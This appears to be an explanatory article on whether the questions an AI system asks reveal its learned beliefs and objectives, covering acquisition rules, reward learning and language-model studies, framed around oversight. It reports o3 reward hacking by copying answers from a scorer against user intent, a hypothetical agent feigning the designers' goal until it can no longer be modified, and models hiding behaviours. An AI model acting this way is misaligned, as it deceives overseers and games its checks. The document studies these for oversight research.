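# Reading an AI's learned objectives from the questions it asks

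## What a question can show about the one who asks it

Some AI systems find out what a person wants partly by asking. A household robot shows its owner two ways of doing a chore and asks which is better. A coding assistant stops halfway through a job to ask which of two designs the programmer had in mind. The person may also learn something about the system from its questions. An overseer, meaning anyone responsible for checking what an AI system is doing, might therefore try to infer from the questions what the system has learned and what it is pursuing. Evidence on whether that works comes from robotics, statistics, cognitive science and research on language models.

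*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot arm that is learning to put away dishes. It has learned from the owner's earlier answers where to stack them, but not how high above the table to carry them. So it shows the owner two movements and asks which is better. In one, the arm keeps the plate close to the table and puts it on the stack. In the other, the arm stays high the whole way and never stacks the plate. The owner correctly concludes that the robot is unsure about the height, but also wrongly concludes that it is unsure whether plates belong in a stack. The robot chose two movements far apart in height because that contrast would get it the clearest answer about height, and the missing stacking was a side effect.

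### Queries, beliefs and uncertainty

A query is a question the system asks a person. It can be a clarification request ("which cabinet did you mean?") or a comparison request, like the robot's, which asks which of several options is better. A query pattern is the record of which queries the system asks, in what order, which it leaves out, and when it stops. The dish robot's owner had only one query to go on. If the next three had all shown neatly stacked plates at different heights, the pattern might have corrected the mistake.

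An AI agent sometimes stops for human input for reasons unrelated to what the person prefers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped work in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The agent stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and to ask for missing passwords, tokens or access in 12%. These last requests reveal little about what the agent thinks anyone wants.

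The dish robot is trying to learn a reward function, a rule that gives every possible behaviour a score, with higher scores for behaviour the person likes better. Habibian and colleagues build theirs from features the robot can measure, such as the height of its hand. Each feature is multiplied by a weight that represents how much the person cares about it and whether they want more or less of it. A negative weight on height means that carrying the plates higher lowers the score. The robot has to infer the weights. Its belief is a probability distribution over the possibilities it is considering, which here are possible weights, and each answer shifts the probabilities.

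Entropy measures how spread out a belief is. *Spot the spy*, a study of an online question-asking game, describes it as the level of unpredictability. For possibilities with probabilities p, entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. If a robot gives "carry low" and "carry high" a probability of 50% each, the entropy of its belief is 1 bit. At 90% and 10% it is about 0.47 bits, and at certainty it is zero. A question is useful if its answer is expected to lower the entropy.

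Low entropy means only that the system is sure, and it may be sure of something false. Calibration is the match between a system's probabilities and how things turn out. About 80% of the statements to which a calibrated system gives an 80% probability are true. A badly calibrated robot that is wrongly certain plates belong in the sink will never ask where they go, and a person watching can't distinguish its silence from that of a robot that knows.

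Anthropic uses the word "calibration" more loosely. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and the company takes this as a sign of "some calibration about its own uncertainty". It adds that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needlessly, and that product features may affect the figures. The finding shows that Claude asks more often on harder tasks, but counting questions can't establish the stricter claim that it asks more often when it is more likely to be wrong.

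### Two meanings of "learned objective"

The phrase "learned objective" can mean what the system has learned about what the person wants, including how unsure it is. This is its model of the user's objective. The phrase can also mean what the system's own behaviour is directed at, which is its operative objective. The two are consistent in a well-behaved assistant, because it acts on its best understanding of the person's wishes, but this consistency isn't guaranteed.

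Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, drew a similar distinction for trained systems. A system may adopt the objective that training rewards as its own goal, which they call internalization, or it may represent that objective as one more fact about its surroundings while pursuing something else, which they call modelling. Both terms refer to the objective used in training, which may itself differ from what anybody wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) therefore distinguishes three things: the "wishes" that designers have in mind, the "blueprint" they use to build the system, and the "behaviour", meaning the objective that best describes what happens. The operative objective is close to "behaviour" in this sense.

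Attributing an operative objective to a system is useful when it helps predict what the system will do in a situation nobody has yet observed. Without that test, objectives are easy to attribute too freely. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap has an objective in a trivial sense, that of behaving like a bottle cap.

An AI model can recognise that a plan goes against the user's intention and still carry it out. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model was asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, o3 wrote code that looked inside the scoring program, found the correct answer already computed there, and returned it. When METR asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, METR added instructions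 to solve the problem in the intended way, or not to cheat, and they made almost no difference.

Suppose o3 had begun by asking (it did not) whether the program had to handle inputs of any length. An observer could reasonably conclude that o3 represented the user as wanting a working program and had not settled what inputs it should accept. Both conclusions could be true, and the observer would still have no warning that the code was going to copy its answer from the scorer. The question would be good evidence about o3's model of the user's objective but poor evidence about its operative objective. The results of the added instructions suggest that a fuller answer from the user would not have helped much either.

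METR also found tasks on which o3 reliably judged that its exploits matched what users intended. In those cases, o3 may have misunderstood the user's objective, and a well-chosen question could reveal that kind of mistake.

### What lies behind a question

An observer can't infer a system's uncertainty from a query alone, even if they only want to know what the system has learned about the user. The query depends on at least four things: what the system believes, what it would use the answer for, how it expects the person to answer, and the drawbacks of asking.

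Observers usually take a question to show something about the asker's beliefs. *Asking the right questions about the psychology of human inquiry* (Coenen, Nelson and Gureckis, 2019) describes an influential hypothesis that people seek information much as a good scientist plans experiments, picking the test that should teach them most. On that view, a question points to a gap in what the asker knows. The review's full title also mentions nine open challenges for research on human inquiry, so the hypothesis is not yet a complete account even of how people ask questions.

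An asker also has a use for the answer. *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke, 2025) describes an imaginary café that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. A customer asks, "Do you have iced tea?" A sensible barista says no and offers the iced coffee, inferring that the customer wants something cold without alcohol. In the paper's model, the customer chooses a question to help make a decision, and the barista infers the decision from the question. But a supplier checking the café's stock could ask the same question, and offering iced coffee wouldn't help them. The purpose also affects which questions are never asked. A robot may not know which tea towel its owner likes best and never ask, because nothing it is about to do depends on the answer.

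A question can also reflect the reply the asker expects. The assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) drafts several candidate questions, then has a language model play a user with a particular intention and write the answer that user would give. It scores the questions by these imagined replies and chooses one. If the imagined user is nothing like the real one, the assistant may pass over a question that would have helped, or ask one that the real user finds pointless. The assistant was then wrong about how this person talks, but an observer could mistake that for confusion about the task.

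The burden of asking is the easiest of the four to overlook. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) asks only if the information it expects to gain about the person's goal outweighs the burden of interrupting. This burden matters relative to the drawbacks of going ahead without asking, and people weigh the two as well. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 people chose replies to questions such as a bar customer's "What drinks do you have?" The person answering either had no idea which of two kinds of drink the customer would like or was almost certain. When there were eight drinks, people asked the customer more often if they were unsure. When there were four, being unsure didn't reliably change how often they asked, but it made them more likely to list every drink.

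Their explanation is expected regret, the amount an asker would lose on average by acting now instead of with full information. In an invented example, naming the right kind of drink is worth 1, naming the wrong kind is worth 0, and reciting the whole menu is worth 1 minus the effort of reciting it.

| What the bartender knows | Effort of reciting the menu | Best move without asking | Expected regret |
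|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (50/50) | 0.6 | Guess, worth 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nothing (50/50) | 0.1 | Recite everything, worth 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 90% sure | 0.6 | Guess, worth 0.9 | 0.1 |

In the model, the chance of asking depends on the regret, so the clueless bartender with a short menu and the nearly certain one with a long menu are equally unlikely to ask. An observer who hears no question and doesn't know the menu's length can't tell them apart.

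A second experiment, with about 120 people, used instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" On a scale of 0 to 100, people rated themselves about 20 points more likely to ask for clarification when an instruction was slightly ambiguous than when it was clear. More ambiguity did not raise the rating further. Higher stakes, such as the risk of breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, raised it by about 4 points. If AI systems behaved like this, we could tell from their questions that they had some doubt, but we could tell little about how much.

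### Five premises

Anthropic calls the stops that an agent makes on its own initiative "an important kind of oversight in deployed systems", since they hand a decision back to a person. Query-based inference also treats these stops as evidence about the system, using the pattern of its queries to try to work out its beliefs and objectives. The case for using this method in oversight rests on five premises, which are tested in the sections that follow.

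1. The system's queries depend on its uncertainty and its aims. If a fixed habit produced them, they would carry no information about either. Training can create such habits. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, the company puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces the choice to pause over the choice to assume. A later query may then come from a real doubt about this user's wishes or from a general tendency to pause when a request looks ambiguous, and a single query won't separate the two.

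2. Different objectives lead to different queries. Inference about the operative objective leans heavily on this. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs five times on a small grid. Its designers want it to reach corner A, its own objective is corner B, and they can modify it only after the first two runs. If it heads for B at once, they correct it and it reaches B once. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times. Such an agent needs to know which corner the designers want just as much as an agent that shares their aim. If both could ask, both might ask the same thing.

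3. An observer can carry out the inference. That takes a roughly correct idea of how the system picks its questions, which the owner of the dish robot lacked. Keurulainen, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning*, simulate a shopper on a car website that shows two cars at a time and asks which suits better. The simulated shopper assumes, correctly, that the site picks pairs to learn as much as possible, and looks for the belief that would make those pairs the most informative ones. Real shoppers start without that assumption, and it may be false.

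4. The system does not choose its queries for their effect on the observer or on the answer. It could do so with good intentions. Keurulainen and colleagues describe a learner that picks questions to make its own belief easy to identify, and Habibian and colleagues built and tested a robot along these lines. But a system able to choose questions that give a true impression of what it has learned might also choose ones that give a false impression, or that steer the person towards a convenient answer.

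5. The inference adds something to other ways of examining the system. An overseer can also ask a model how confident it is, watch what it does, or inspect its internal workings, and some models are hard cases for any method: Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 with hidden behaviours that the models do not admit to when asked directly. Queries are cheap to collect, because the system produces them in the course of its work. To earn a place beside the other methods, they would have to reveal something those methods miss, or reveal it sooner.

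## How a learning system chooses what to ask

The premise that a system's queries depend on its uncertainty and its aims is easiest to check where engineers have specified how the system chooses them. Engineers call such a system an active learner. It generates possible queries, scores each one, and asks the person the highest-scoring one. The scoring formula is its acquisition rule, and most of the systems described below use one of four such rules.

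### Four acquisition rules

The simplest rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the queries whose answers are least certain. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, used it to train a program to sort news stories by topic with fewer human labels. After each round of labelling, they refitted the program, which then picked the stories whose probability of belonging to a category was closest to 50%. The method reached a given level of performance with as little as one five-hundredth of the labels otherwise needed. When a query has more than two possible answers, a common version picks the query q whose answer a has the highest entropy, written H(a | q).

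Uncertainty sampling goes wrong when an answer is unpredictable for reasons the system can't learn about. Suppose a user picks one of two playlists at random every morning. A music assistant will never predict the choice with more than 50% confidence, so "Which playlist today?" gets the top score every day, even though the answers don't improve the assistant's predictions.

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky's *Query by Committee* (1992) describes a way to avoid this problem. The learner keeps several models that all fit the answers so far and asks about the cases on which they disagree. If two models put the chance of a yes from the user at 99% and two put it at 1%, the answer will show which pair is wrong. If all four put it at 50%, as they eventually would for the playlists, they agree, so the learner has no reason to ask. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so uncertainty sampling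 can't distinguish them.

Expected information gain is older than either. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, took entropy from Claude Shannon's theory of communication and used it to measure how much an experiment would add to what the experimenter already believed. Let θ stand for whatever the system is unsure about, such as the person's preferences. Then

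EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ P(a | q) H(θ | q, a)

This is the entropy of the belief now, minus its average entropy after the answer, with each answer weighted by how likely the system thinks it is. The same quantity can be written another way:

EIG(q) = H(a | q) − Σ P(θ) H(a | q, θ)

The first term is the uncertainty-sampling score. The second subtracts the unpredictability that would remain even if the system knew θ, which is all of the unpredictability in the case of the playlists. A committee is a rough substitute for the full belief about θ, with each model representing one possible value. Calculated this way, the disagreement among the four confident models is 0.92 bits.

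If the person always answers correctly, the second term is zero and the best yes-or-no question is the one that splits the possibilities evenly. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) proves this when all the possibilities are equally likely. In one of its examples, four programs satisfy the request "Write a function to search for an item in a list". One returns true or false, two return a single position (they differ when the item is missing), and one returns every position. "Should it return true or false?" separates one program from three and gives 0.81 bits. "Should it return a single position?" separates two from two and gives 1 bit. Showing the user all four programs and asking which is right would give 2 bits, but the user would have to read them all. Kobalczyk and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for the effort of answering from the information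 gain.

Lindley's measure was meant for experiments that aim at knowledge and not at a decision. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) dealt with decisions. If d is an option open to the system and U(d) is how well that option turns out, the value of information is

VOI(q) = Σ P(a | q) max E[U(d) | q, a] − max E[U(d)]

where each maximum is taken over the options. The first part is how well the system expects to do if it hears the answer and then chooses; the second is how well it expects to do if it chooses now. In an example from the UBC Wiki, the value is the most a gambler would pay a fortune teller for the result of a match. For a question that settles everything, it equals the expected regret of the bartender who didn't know which drinks a customer wanted. If every possible answer would lead to the same choice, it is zero, however many bits the answer carries.

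### A travel assistant with one question to ask

Suppose a travel assistant is about to book a flight and has time for one question. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to the user preferring an aisle seat to a window seat, and 0.1 to the user needing a refundable ticket. The two are unrelated, and the user will answer truthfully.

Information gain ranks the seat question first. Answering either question would remove all of the uncertainty about it, so the information gain equals the full entropy, which is 1 bit for the seat and 0.47 bits for the ticket. Uncertainty sampling gives the same ranking, as does a committee of ten models in which five predict an aisle seat and one predicts a refundable ticket.

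The value of information depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong seat and 20 for a wrong ticket, whichever way the ticket is wrong. If the assistant guesses the seat, its average penalty is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Its best guess about the ticket is the ordinary, non-refundable kind, with an average penalty of 0.1 × 20 = 2. Answering either question would remove its penalty, so the ticket question is worth four times as much. If the penalty for a wrong ticket is only 2, the average falls to 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and the assistant should ask about the seat.

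| Acquisition rule | Seat question | Ticket question | The assistant asks about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling (chance that the best guess is wrong) | 0.5 | 0.1 | the seat |
| Committee of ten (variance of the votes) | 0.25 | 0.09 | the seat |
| Expected information gain | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | the seat |
| Value of information, wrong ticket costs 20 | 0.5 | 2 | the ticket |
| Value of information, wrong ticket costs 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | the seat |

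The assistant's belief is the same in every row, although the question changes.

A safe fallback also changes which question the assistant asks. In reality, an unneeded refundable ticket wastes only the surcharge. If the surcharge counts as a loss of 0.4, the assistant can buy every user a refundable ticket and lose 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 on average. The ticket question is then worth 0.36, less than the seat question, even though leaving a user with a ticket they can't cancel still counts as a loss of 20.

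The rules also differ on when to stop. An assistant that follows the value of information stops once no question is expected to improve the booking enough to justify the interruption. If the penalty is 0.3 for an interruption and 2 for a wrong ticket, it asks about the seat and then buys the ordinary ticket without asking, though it is still 10% unsure that the ticket is right. An assistant that follows information gain keeps asking until it is certain, unless a designer decides how many bits an answer must provide to be worth an interruption.

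### Comparisons and invented scenes in reward learning

Reward learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from people's judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to train systems that controlled simulated robots or played Atari games. A person watched two clips of a system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better. A neural network called the reward predictor learned to score behaviour to fit these choices. If the scores for each moment add up to R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂). A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour.

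Christiano and colleagues trained three reward predictors on different random samples of the answers. To choose comparisons, they drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they meant to show, had each predictor estimate which clip the person would choose, and showed the person the pairs on which the estimates varied most. On some tasks, this rule led to worse performance than random selection. They called the rule a crude approximation and said that ideally they would choose comparisons by the expected value of information.

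A later dissertation, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, tried to explain the mixed result and found that the advantage over random queries depends on two properties that vary widely with the environment and the task. Part of the difficulty may be that neural networks give poor estimates of their own uncertainty, especially early in training. A committee's queries also won't point an observer to a mistake that all three predictors share, because the predictors don't disagree about it.

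According to the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), Sadigh and colleagues (2017) looked for comparisons that would eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible. All these methods pick from behaviour that the system can already produce. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), Reddy, Dragan and colleagues had the system invent scenes instead. They illustrate this with the trolley problem. If one track is always empty, someone who wants to save the most lives and someone who refuses to divert harm onto a bystander may always give the same answers. The learner has to invent a scene with people on both tracks to tell them apart.

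Reddy and colleagues would have liked to score scenes by the value of information. They couldn't compute it, because that would mean working out, for every possible answer, how the retrained agent would then behave, and in an environment they assumed they didn't know. They used four substitutes and generated a query for each:

- the scene on which a committee of reward models disagrees most;
- the scene with the highest predicted reward, in case the model is wrongly impressed by it;
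- the scene with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of danger;
- the scene least like any that the person has already labelled.

Another term in the score favoured realistic scenes. In these experiments, a program simulated the person who labelled each moment as good, unsafe or neutral.

In one test, an agent on a flat map had to reach a goal area and avoid a trap in the upper right. The early examples showed it moving up and right from the lower left corner to the goal. The model wrongly learned that going further up and right was even better, so its first highest-reward queries were places in the far upper right corner, beyond the goal, where an agent trained on that model would have headed. The simulated user labelled those places neutral, and later highest-reward queries fell inside the goal. The lowest-reward queries fell inside the trap, and the queries chosen for disagreement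 fell along the edges of both. The finished model recognised every unsafe place, and the agent trained on it never entered the trap. Agents trained by methods that used only queries about behaviour in the training environment failed 75% of the time when they started from the opposite corner.

This is the clearest case so far of a query pattern that exposes a learned objective, and Reddy and colleagues noted that an overseer could use it. People can watch the queries and stop when they are satisfied with what the model treats as good and bad. They can also check whether the "uncertain" scenes are truly borderline or would be obvious to a person. Both checks require knowing which rule produced each scene. In a car-racing game, the lowest-reward queries showed the car leaving the road as fast as possible. A viewer who took these for highest-reward queries would conclude that the model treated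 crashing as good. The queries chosen for novelty showed a car standing still, only because the earlier examples had mostly shown cars moving.

The usefulness of each rule varied by task. Dropping disagreement queries hurt learning in the map task, while dropping lowest-reward queries hurt most in the racing game. When Reddy and colleagues removed the pressure towards realism in the racing game, the scenes scored better on the rules but became hard to understand. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022) later used the method as a baseline, with a perfect physics simulator in place of a learned one. More recent work applies the old rules to questions in ordinary language.

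### Whether language models ask informative questions

A language model has no explicit acquisition rule. It generates questions as it does any other text, one token at a time, and they may or may not be good by the standards above. Kobalczyk and colleagues suspected that models would be worse at asking questions than at solving problems, perhaps because clarifying questions are rare in their training text.

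*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) measured the quality of models' questions with a version of Battleship. Four ships are hidden on a grid of 64 squares. On each turn, a player called the Captain either fires at a square or asks a yes-or-no question, and a partner who can see the ships answers. The Captain has 15 questions and 40 shots. The researchers collected 126 games from 42 people, then had three language models play Captain for 54 games each, with GPT-5 giving the answers.

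To score a question, they had a language model translate it into a short computer program and ran the program on a large sample of boards that fitted everything known so far. The share of boards on which the answer came out as "yes", weighted by how likely each board was, gave the probability p of a yes. They assumed that one answer in ten would be wrong (ε = 0.1), which makes the expected information gain

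EIG = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with the given probability. With perfect answers, the best question would be worth 1 bit. With one error in ten, it is worth 0.531.

| Captain | Information per question (bits) | Questions worth nothing | Questions per game | Targeting score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.470 | 0.2% | 8.0 | 0.716 |
| People | 0.351 | 2.8% | 8.2 | 0.615 |
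| GPT-4o | 0.296 | 14.6% | 14.1 | 0.450 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.242 | 18.5% | 14.9 | 0.367 |

GPT-5's questions reached 89% of the maximum, people's reached 66%, and Llama-4-Scout's reached 46%. Nearly a fifth of Llama-4-Scout's questions could already be answered from the board or an earlier reply. When each model drafted up to ten questions and a program picked the best, all three models rose to between 0.469 and 0.499 bits. So even the weakest model could write good questions, but it didn't reliably pick them.

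These figures don't show that GPT-5 would follow an information-gain rule without being told to, because the instructions told the models to ask whatever would gain the most information. An assistant in ordinary use gets no such instruction and has to consider the user's patience. The scores are also based on what an ideal player would believe, not on what the model believed. When Llama-4-Scout asks a question that scores zero, it may have failed to draw a conclusion from the board, in which case the question reflects its confusion, or it may have drawn the conclusion and asked anyway. The scores don't distinguish between these two cases, and an observer would want to know which one occurred.

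The link between questions and later decisions was even weaker. Better questions raised GPT-4o's information per question from 0.296 to 0.476 bits but its targeting score by only 0.021. When GPT-4o asked its own questions but a program chose the shots, its score rose from 0.450 to 0.727, so the answers had contained useful information that GPT-4o wasn't using. A program that asked nothing and always fired at the square most likely to contain a ship scored 0.614. GPT-5 and the human players kept some questions for later, while Llama-4-Scout tended to use up all 15 at the start. The researchers corrected this with a simple value-of-information rule, under which the model asks only if the answer should raise the chance of hitting a ship on the next shot by enough to justify the delay. Adding that rule to the programs that chose questions and shots brought Llama-4-Scout's targeting score to 0.764,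 above GPT-5's.

How well a model asks questions also depends on the game. In a version of *Guess Who?* with 100 characters and eight questions, GPT-4o never asked a worthless question, and just 0.6% of Llama-4-Scout's questions were worthless. Anyone who judged these two models by *Guess Who?* would badly overestimate how closely their questions follow their uncertainty in Battleship.

### Building the rule in, or training it in

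One remedy is to let the language model write the questions and have ordinary code choose among them. *BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) gives the example of a patient who says only that they have been having headaches. A language model lists what is unresolved, such as whether the trigger pattern is acute, chronic or episodic, and labels each possibility likely, neutral or unlikely. It then drafts questions and uses the same labels to estimate how a patient would answer under each possibility. Code turns the labels into probabilities, picks the question with the highest expected information gain, and updates the probabilities after the reply. The 1984 PATHFINDER system chose observations in much the same way to diagnose lymph node diseases.

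The questions in such a system depend on a belief that an overseer can read. But that belief is a table built from the language model's labels, and it may not match what the model would rely on if it acted alone. Kobalczyk and colleagues rely even less on the model's own probabilities. They sample possible solutions from the model and deliberately treat them all as equally likely, because the model's preferences may not be the user's. A question chosen this way gives evidence about which solutions the model generated, but little about which it rated most probable.

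The other remedy is training. *CLAIM* (2026) uses information gain to build training examples. For each request, it compares how widely a model's answers vary before and after each candidate clarification, and keeps the question that narrows them most. Echarghaoui and colleagues used their system as a teacher for a small Llama model. A separate, fixed model then answered medical cases using the information that the small model's questions had drawn out. Its accuracy rose by a relative 8.1% when the small model had been trained to imitate the teacher's questions, and by a relative 12.1% when the small model had been rewarded for each reduction in uncertainty. The trained model asks questions without running the calculation, so its questions are no longer guaranteed to come from an explicit belief.

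Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model, the clarifier, to ask questions on behalf of an agent handling retail and airline requests. They knew each simulated user's true goal G. The clarifier's reward for a question was the amount by which the exchange raised the model's probability of that goal:

reward = log P(G | conversation, question, answer) − log P(G | conversation)

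They averaged this over the words of the goal so that long goals didn't count for more. If the clarifier asks nothing, the two terms are equal and the reward is zero. A pointless question can make the true goal look less likely, so its reward can be negative.

Before training, the clarifier asked 4.2 questions per task and the agent succeeded slightly less often than with no clarifier at all (14.9% against 15.4%). After training, it asked 1.3 questions and success rose to 17.8%. The gain is small in absolute terms, about two more of the 115 retail tasks, but it appeared with all five agent models tested and averaged 3.7 points. Using a language model to judge the quality of the questions worked much worse, evidently because a question can look good without addressing anything the agent needs to know. The clarifier trained that way did equally well on retail tasks, but on the unfamiliar airline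 tasks success fell to 8%, from 14.3% with no questions.

Rewarding information gain does not guarantee that each question reflects a doubt either. Deng and colleagues had to make their simulated user strict, because a helpful one would reveal the goal in response to any vague question, and the clarifier would be rewarded without having identified what was missing. Their formula also uses the user's true goal, whereas expected information gain uses only the system's belief. This difference matters when inferring a system's objectives from its questions.

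The travel assistant, for example, assigns a probability of 0.1 to the user needing a refundable ticket. If the user does need one, the answer raises the probability of the truth from 0.1 to 1, a gain of 3.3 bits. If not, the probability rises from 0.9 to 1, a gain of 0.15 bits. Weighted by the assistant's own probabilities, the average is 0.47 bits, which is the expected information gain. But suppose half the users in training need refundable tickets. The average reward is then 1.7 bits, more than the 1 bit for asking about the seat, so training would push the assistant to ask about the ticket. This would help users, but it would mislead an observer who took the question as a sign that the assistant was unsure about the ticket, because the assistant is 90% confident and has merely learned to ask where it tends to be wrong.

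For an explicit active learner, then, the first premise is true by design, and an observer who knows the rule can rely on it. For a language model, it has to be measured. A tester would need to change what the model believes, or how serious a mistake would be, and see whether its questions change. A high average information gain or a better success rate is no substitute for this test. If the tester adds to the traveller's profile that they always choose the aisle, the model should stop asking about the seat. If the tester makes the trip likely to be cancelled, the model should ask about the ticket earlier. A model that asks the same two questions in every version is asking them out of habit.

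## Working backwards from questions to beliefs and aims

An acquisition rule starts from a belief and an objective and produces a question. An observer who has only the question must reason in the other direction. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of evidence. For each objective the system might have, the observer takes how plausible it seemed beforehand (the prior) and multiplies by how likely a system with that objective would be to ask what this one asked:

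P(objective | queries) ∝ P(objective) × P(query 1 | objective) × P(query 2 | objective, first answer) × …

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior, the new probability of each objective.

### One question from the travel assistant

Suppose an observer knows that the travel assistant scores questions by the value of information, and also knows the assistant's beliefs and the loss it assigns to a wrong seat. The observer doesn't know whether the assistant assigns a loss of 20 or 2 to a wrong ticket, and initially gives each possibility a 50% probability.

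If the assistant always asked the most valuable question, a single question would settle the matter. Real systems are less regular, so observers usually assume a softmax rule, under which a more valuable question is more likely but not certain:

P(q) = e^(V(q)/T) / Σ e^(V(q′)/T)

V(q) is the value of question q, and the sum runs over every question the system could have asked. T is the temperature. At a high temperature the choice is almost random, and at a low one the system almost always picks the best question. As before, the seat question is worth 0.5, and the ticket question is worth 2 or 0.2, depending on the loss. At a temperature of 1, this gives:

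| First question | Probability if a wrong ticket costs 20 | Probability if it costs 2 | Observer's new probability for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Seat | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.24 |

After a ticket question, the observer puts the probability that the stakes are high at about two-thirds. A seat question is stronger evidence that the stakes are low, because an assistant with 20 at stake would rarely ask it first. If the assistant held the same belief in five separate bookings and opened each with the ticket question, the probability of high stakes would reach 0.96.

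Usually the observer doesn't know the belief either, so each candidate explanation has to combine a belief with an objective. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) describes a program that infers both from an agent's actions. It lists the agent's possible goals and initial beliefs, such as which box probably holds a key, and computes a probability for every combination.

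### A simulated doctor's priorities

*Inverse Active Sensing* (Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2020) develops this inference furthest for a system that gathers information. Its main example is a doctor who orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis. Choosing a test, like choosing a question to ask a person, involves deciding what to find out next and when to stop.

The doctor tries to keep down a loss with three parts:

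loss = a(θ) × wrong + b(θ) × late + Σ c(λ) × price(λ)

Here θ is the patient's true condition, and the sum covers every test λ that the doctor orders. "Wrong" is 1 if the doctor gives the wrong diagnosis before the deadline and 0 otherwise. "Late" is 1 if the deadline arrives before a diagnosis, for instance because the patient develops a complication. The weights a, b and c represent how much this doctor cares about accuracy, speed and the burden of each test. Accuracy and speed can matter more for some conditions than for others. The deadline depends on the doctor's choices, since an invasive test may itself bring on a complication.

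At each step, the doctor can order any test or stop and give any diagnosis. Let Q be the loss the doctor should expect after taking an action and carrying on from there. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(−ρQ). This is the softmax rule again, with ρ as the inverse temperature. At ρ = 0, the doctor is equally likely to choose any action.

The observer infers three things together: the weights (written η), the noise ρ, and the type of strategy κ. One type plans optimally to the end of the case. Another, called greedy, looks only one step ahead, and a third picks whatever test is most informative. The joint posterior is

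P(κ, η, ρ | records) ∝ P(κ) P(η | κ) P(ρ) × Π P(action | belief; κ, η, ρ)

where the product covers every action in every case. The belief appears in this formula but isn't among the unknowns. The observer sees each test result, knows how reliable the tests are and knows what the doctor believed at the outset, and so can calculate the belief at every step.

In one simulation, the doctor had a single test for other illnesses that could complicate a patient's surgery. The accuracy weights were 0.25 for wrongly reporting an illness and 0.75 for missing one. Starting with all weights equally plausible, the method produced a posterior from 300 simulated cases that peaked at the true weights. When the researchers varied the noise, the posterior peaked at the true noise level too.

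The simulation shows that choices about gathering information can reveal what the chooser cares about, but the conditions were favourable. The observer assumed the correct type of strategy, optimal planning with softmax noise, and the doctor's starting beliefs varied randomly across the whole range from case to case. Jarrett and van der Schaar caution that if every case began with the same belief, there might be far too little variation to estimate the weights.

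They also tested the method with a wrong assumption about the doctor's strategy. They simulated a greedy doctor who demanded more certainty before diagnosing one condition than the other, and interpreted the records as if the doctor planned optimally. The inferred accuracy weights still ranked the two conditions in a medically sensible order. They add that the mismatch can't be too large, since a doctor who acted entirely at random would produce nonsense. They interpret the weights as a description of what a doctor's behaviour effectively prioritises, not as something real doctors calculate. This is close to what an overseer wants to know about an operative objective.

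### Inferring the rule from real searches

The doctor was simulated, but people's searches can be analyzed in a similar way. In *Inverse Bayesian Optimization*, Sandholtz, Miyamoto and colleagues (2021) tried to infer the acquisition rules of 28 people looking for a hidden target on a screen. Participants clicked close to their previous position and received a score that rose as they approached the target. Each participant played at least 228 rounds, with three to ten moves per round.

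The second click was the informative one because, after the first, a participant knew how the score changed in one direction but nothing about the direction at right angles to it. They could continue along the same line to use what they knew, or turn 90 degrees to explore. The researchers compared these second clicks with three standard rules from engineering that balance the two aims differently.

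Many participants explored more than any of the three rules allows. The researchers therefore added a minimum turning angle, which could differ depending on whether the first click had raised or lowered the score. This improved predictions for 22 of the 28 participants, tested on rounds held back from the analysis. Some participants turned sharply regardless of the first click's result, and others nearly always carried straight on.

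The researchers could make this inference only because they could assume what participants believed. They had designed the scoring so that the score rose or fell at a nearly constant rate near any click, and participants knew this. Sandholtz and colleagues call this design crucial because it let them separate uncertainty about people's beliefs from uncertainty about their rules. Overseers of a deployed assistant seldom have that kind of control.

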